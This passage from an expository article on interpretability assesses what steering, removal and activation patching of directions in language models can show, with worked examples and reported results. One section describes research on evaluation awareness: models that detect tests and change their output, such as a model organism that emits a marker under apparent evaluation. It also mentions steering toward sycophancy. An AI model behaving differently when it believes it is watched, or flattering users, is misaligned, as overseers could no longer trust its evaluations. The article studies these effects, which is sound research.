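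The paper contrasts fabrication with a formatting habit. When asked for data in JSON, a standard text format, Gemma always wrapped it in code-block markers. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output vector of the opening marker from that of the opening brace, which begins JSON without markers. Projections onto the resulting direction separated answers with markers from those without. Adding the direction at a strength of 3.5 removed the markers from every answer, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

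It isn't surprising that one direction does both jobs here. Apart from a final rescaling, a token's logit is the dot product of its output vector with the last activation. If w is the difference between two output vectors, the difference between the two logits is

f = w·h

The projection onto w then determines which of the two tokens the model favors, and its gradient is w. At the last layer, therefore, the same direction both reads the choice and changes it, by construction. Fabrication has no such pair of tokens, because a false answer can begin in many ways.

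### Why the angle didn't predict steering

Galeone and colleagues first hoped that the angle between a detection direction and a steering direction would show whether a behaviour is steerable. For fabrication, they measured the angle to a refusal direction built from output vectors for words such as "cannot". The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to both detection directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the one built from output vectors and −0.06 to the difference in means. Unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude.

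When they measured formatting the same way, with a detection direction computed from activations, that direction's similarity to the steering direction was also close to chance. The apparent alignment had come from using one vector for both detection and steering. The angle between the two directions was the same for a behaviour they could control completely and one they could control only partly, so it couldn't predict how much control steering would give them.

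Many directions can detect the same concept. If two classes differ strongly along two perpendicular directions, each gives a high d, and a researcher might find either one. The two detection directions for invented names had a similarity of only 0.11, although both separated the classes almost perfectly.

More than one direction can steer a model's output. If the gradient g of the output has equal components along two perpendicular directions, a push along either has the same effect. We therefore can't infer whether a direction steers from the fact that it is perpendicular to one that does. That depends on its dot product with g, which has to be measured by intervening.

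Comparisons between models confirm that the angle leaves out too much. Llama 3.2-1B refused every question about invented names and Qwen 2.5-1.5B refused 40%, but the similarity was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested. In Gemma 2-2B, instruction tuning barely changed the similarity, from 0.1197 to 0.1200, but the gap between invented and real names along the detection direction went from −23.2 to +49.8.

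Galeone and colleagues suggest testing instead whether the direction that steers also detects. The formatting direction did, with an AUROC near 1, while the refusal direction reached only about 0.7 on invented names. The test fits both behaviours, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

They also rotated the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction. On new questions that mentioned plausible-sounding invented things, such as the Treaty of Valmora, this raised refusals from 13% to 60%. The improvement could come mostly from the detection direction itself, because they didn't try the unrotated direction on those questions, and in an earlier test on 20 invented names, the rotation added only one refusal.

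### Evaluation awareness and correct answers

A direction can also steer behaviour that its projections don't predict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared projections from 1,000 MASK prompts with how openly the model's replies mentioned being tested, which GPT-5.4 rated from 0 to 3. Across six models, the rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. In four of them, it was weaker than the correlation for the best random direction.

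Yet pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average rating in three of the four models that the paper steered. The largest increase was about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Results in the fourth model, Qwen3-32B, were erratic, and some pushes made it produce empty replies. The main steering results include no random pushes of the same length for comparison, which matters because some pushes were nearly as long as the activations. But pushing the opposite way had a smaller effect, so the increase probably didn't come only from disrupting the model.

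The weak correlation may come partly from the ratings. At least 93.9% of unsteered replies scored 0, which leaves little variation to predict. In a second set of ratings, from 0 to 100, more than half of the replies from the trained Olmo models scored above zero, compared with 3% to 6% in the first set. The two sets agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Such a correlation therefore doesn't rule out that the models use the direction.

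*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a true steering failure. It studied a looped model, which passes activations through the same layers several times, and tried to steer it towards correct answers. It tested seven ways of choosing the direction, including the probe's weights, the difference in means and three small trained networks. All seven changed the output, but none consistently raised the share of correct answers to new questions. One of the trained networks improved its score in training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks.

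Correctness may be especially hard to steer. A probe could predict correct answers by detecting from a model's activations that a question is easy. Easiness would be a real cause of the model's success, but shifting the activations to resemble those for an easy question wouldn't make the question easier, so it wouldn't supply a missing fact or fix an error in the working.

### What a failed push leaves open

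If adding a direction to a model's activations has no effect, the researcher may only have chosen the wrong layer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that adding a direction at three layers at once in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced the AUROC for distinguishing between evaluation and deployment prompts from 0.676 to 0.552. That effect was about seven times as large as the effect at any single layer, and a matching random control had no effect. A researcher who added the direction at only one layer might have concluded that it did nothing.

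Steering can also be weak when the concept clearly affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that tends to output a particular marker when the prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker rate to nearly zero on every dataset. Steering vectors worked less well than these instructions. The model must use some information about evaluation, so the weaker effect of steering reflects the limits of the vectors.

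The result also depends on how strong the push is and which outcome is measured. A push that is too weak changes little, and one that is too strong can make the text incoherent before the behaviour appears. Measuring a different outcome can even reverse the result. The sycophancy direction, for example, moved Bajwa and Poesio's yes-or-no verdicts the wrong way at the same strength that made the model's own replies highly sycophantic.

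### What a harmless removal leaves open

Removal has a different weakness, because the model may hold more than one copy of the information. Suppose a model decides between two answers by the sign of h₁ + h₃, and both coordinates contain the concept, as in the first example. Deleting h₁ leaves h₃, which has the same sign, so the decision doesn't change. Deleting only h₃ doesn't change it either. Each test suggests that the model doesn't use the deleted coordinate, although it uses both.

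Later layers can also compensate for the removal of a concept by recomputing it from other tokens or by relying on another pathway. A researcher can reduce the uncertainty by removing the concept from every token and several layers at once, then fitting new probes to check that it hasn't reappeared. Such a large intervention is more likely to damage the model in other ways, so it needs a random control of the same size.

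This objection applies less to the BERT experiment than to most, because the experiment altered the final activations, so only the word predictor could compensate. But this design can't show whether the earlier layers used phrase boundaries.

### What a successful push leaves open

When a push along v changes the model's behaviour, pushes along many other directions would have changed it too. The effect of a small push depends only on g·v, so every vector with the same dot product with g has the same effect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, measuring one behaviour determines only this dot product and leaves 4,095 dimensions undetermined, so the experiment can't show that v is the model's own representation of the concept.

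Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim, about the whole output. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in every logit for a small change in each coordinate of the activation. If v₀ is a vector for which Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

If J maps v₀ to zero, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect on all the logits, to a first approximation, and if one such v₀ exists, there are infinitely many. The algebra is correct, but it requires a v₀ that J maps to zero for every prompt, and J changes from prompt to prompt.

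The evidence that such vectors exist is weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of idle dimensions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and find that Llama-3.1-8B's activations vary appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. If each prompt supplied one activation, the sample could vary in at most 199 dimensions in any model. Later layers could also still respond to a push in a direction where activations normally don't vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between how activations vary and how later layers respond.

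They also tested the claim directly by steering Llama and Qwen with v, both alone and with a random perpendicular vector added, for five traits including formality and politeness. Classifiers scored the outputs, and Cohen's d between the two sets of scores averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With 100 prompts per condition, sampling noise alone would give about 0.11 if the samples were independent, so the extra vector seems to have made little difference to the measured traits.

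Venkatesh and Kurapath found that the perpendicular vector did change the model's predictions, shifting the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering itself had. In a further test on familiar prompts, d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but more noise would make d smaller by increasing its denominator. Their results support the claim that different vectors can have similar effects on one trait, but don't show that the vectors are interchangeable.

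A steering effect also has to exceed that of a fair control, and one random direction may not be enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards and away from social events. A single random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. The probe's direction still had a clear effect compared with the random one (+23.7 and −17.8 points at the lower strength), but a weaker effect could have appeared or disappeared depending on which random direction the researchers drew. Testing many random directions shows how much the result varies by chance.

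### Patching and its illusion

Patching avoids pushing activations to arbitrary values. It runs the model on a source text and a target text that differ in the concept, then gives the target the source's projection onto w:

h′ = h + ((h_source − h)·w)w

If the output for the target moves towards the output for the source, the information along w is enough to change the behaviour. The new projection comes from a real text, so it can't be unnaturally large, but the altered activation as a whole may be unlike any the model normally produces.

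Even patching can identify a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* and found instances in GPT-2. The three-coordinate example shows how it happens. The output is f = 2h₂ + h₃, so in ordinary texts the concept reaches the output only through the third coordinate. The direction w = (1, 1, 0)/√2 has no component along that coordinate.

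Without the noise, the target is (−1, 0, −1) and the source is (1, 0, 1). Their projections onto w differ by √2, so patching adds (1, 1, 0) to the target and gives (0, 1, −1). The output changes from −1 to 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which is the source's output, so the patch seems to have transferred the whole concept.

This happens because w combines a coordinate that contains the concept but has no effect with one that has a strong effect but doesn't normally vary. The two texts differ in the first coordinate, and the patch turns that difference into a change in the second coordinate.

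The other tests don't expose the problem. The value of d along w is 10, the same as along the third coordinate. Adding a unit of w raises f by 1.41, compared with 1 for the third coordinate, so w appears to steer better. Deleting the component along w from the source gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of zero, as if the concept had been removed. A direction can therefore separate the classes, steer the output, damage it when removed and transfer the behaviour when patched, without being part of the computation the model performs on ordinary text.

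Patching the two parts separately exposes the problem. Patching only the first coordinate has no effect because f does not depend on it, and patching only the second has none because its value is zero in both texts. In a real network, if the next operation is linear, a researcher can similarly split a direction into a part that has no effect on the operation's output and a part that does. If patching the second part alone has no effect, the result of patching both together is misleading.

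### Averages over mixed examples

An average effect can hide large differences between examples. If steering along a direction raises a score by 10 points on half the questions and lowers it by 10 on the rest, the average change is zero, even though the direction affects every answer. This is a realistic concern, because steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way in Braun and colleagues' work.

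The measured effect of removing a concept can also depend on which words are tested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues broke down the effect of removing basic part-of-speech information from BERT by type of word. With mean projection, accuracy fell by 68 percentage points on determiners such as "the" and by 5 on nouns, and didn't change on verbs. Judging by the percentages, the test probably included only about 34 determiners, 52 verbs and 117 nouns, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, researchers who tested mostly verbs could have concluded that BERT doesn't use parts of speech.

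Sadeghi and Becker found a similar split when steering towards "unknown". Steering turned uncertain wrong answers into "I don't know" far more readily than confident ones. An average over both kinds would depend on how many of each the test contained, and would overstate how well steering works on confident errors.

### What each intervention can establish

The table sets out the three interventions and the conclusions that each one supports.

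| Intervention | What it tests | Controls it needs | What an effect supports | What no effect supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Whether the output changes when activations move further along the direction | Many random directions of equal length or equal side effect; several layers and strengths; a check that the text is still coherent | Later layers respond to this push, though other directions may work equally well and the model may not normally use this one | This push doesn't change this measure at the layers and strengths tested |
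| Removal | Whether the output depends on what the direction contains | The same number of random directions; new probes to check that the concept is gone; restoring the labels to check that nothing else is missing | The output depends on something removed, which is the concept only if the controls succeed | The output doesn't need this information from this place, though there may be copies or compensation |
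| Patching | Whether a value from another text is enough to transfer the behaviour | Patches between texts that share a label; random directions; separate patches of each part of the direction | The value can change the behaviour, and the model probably uses it if the separate patches agree | Changing this value alone isn't enough at this layer and token |

A claim that a model doesn't use a concept also needs a positive control, a concept that the same procedure shows the model does use. Otherwise, finding no effect could mean that the procedure is too weak to detect one. The BERT experiment had such a control, since removing the basic part of speech from the same activations did far more damage than removing random directions. Its evidence that phrase boundaries go unused is therefore stronger than the evidence from a single failed steering vector, at least for BERT's final layer when the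 word is visible.
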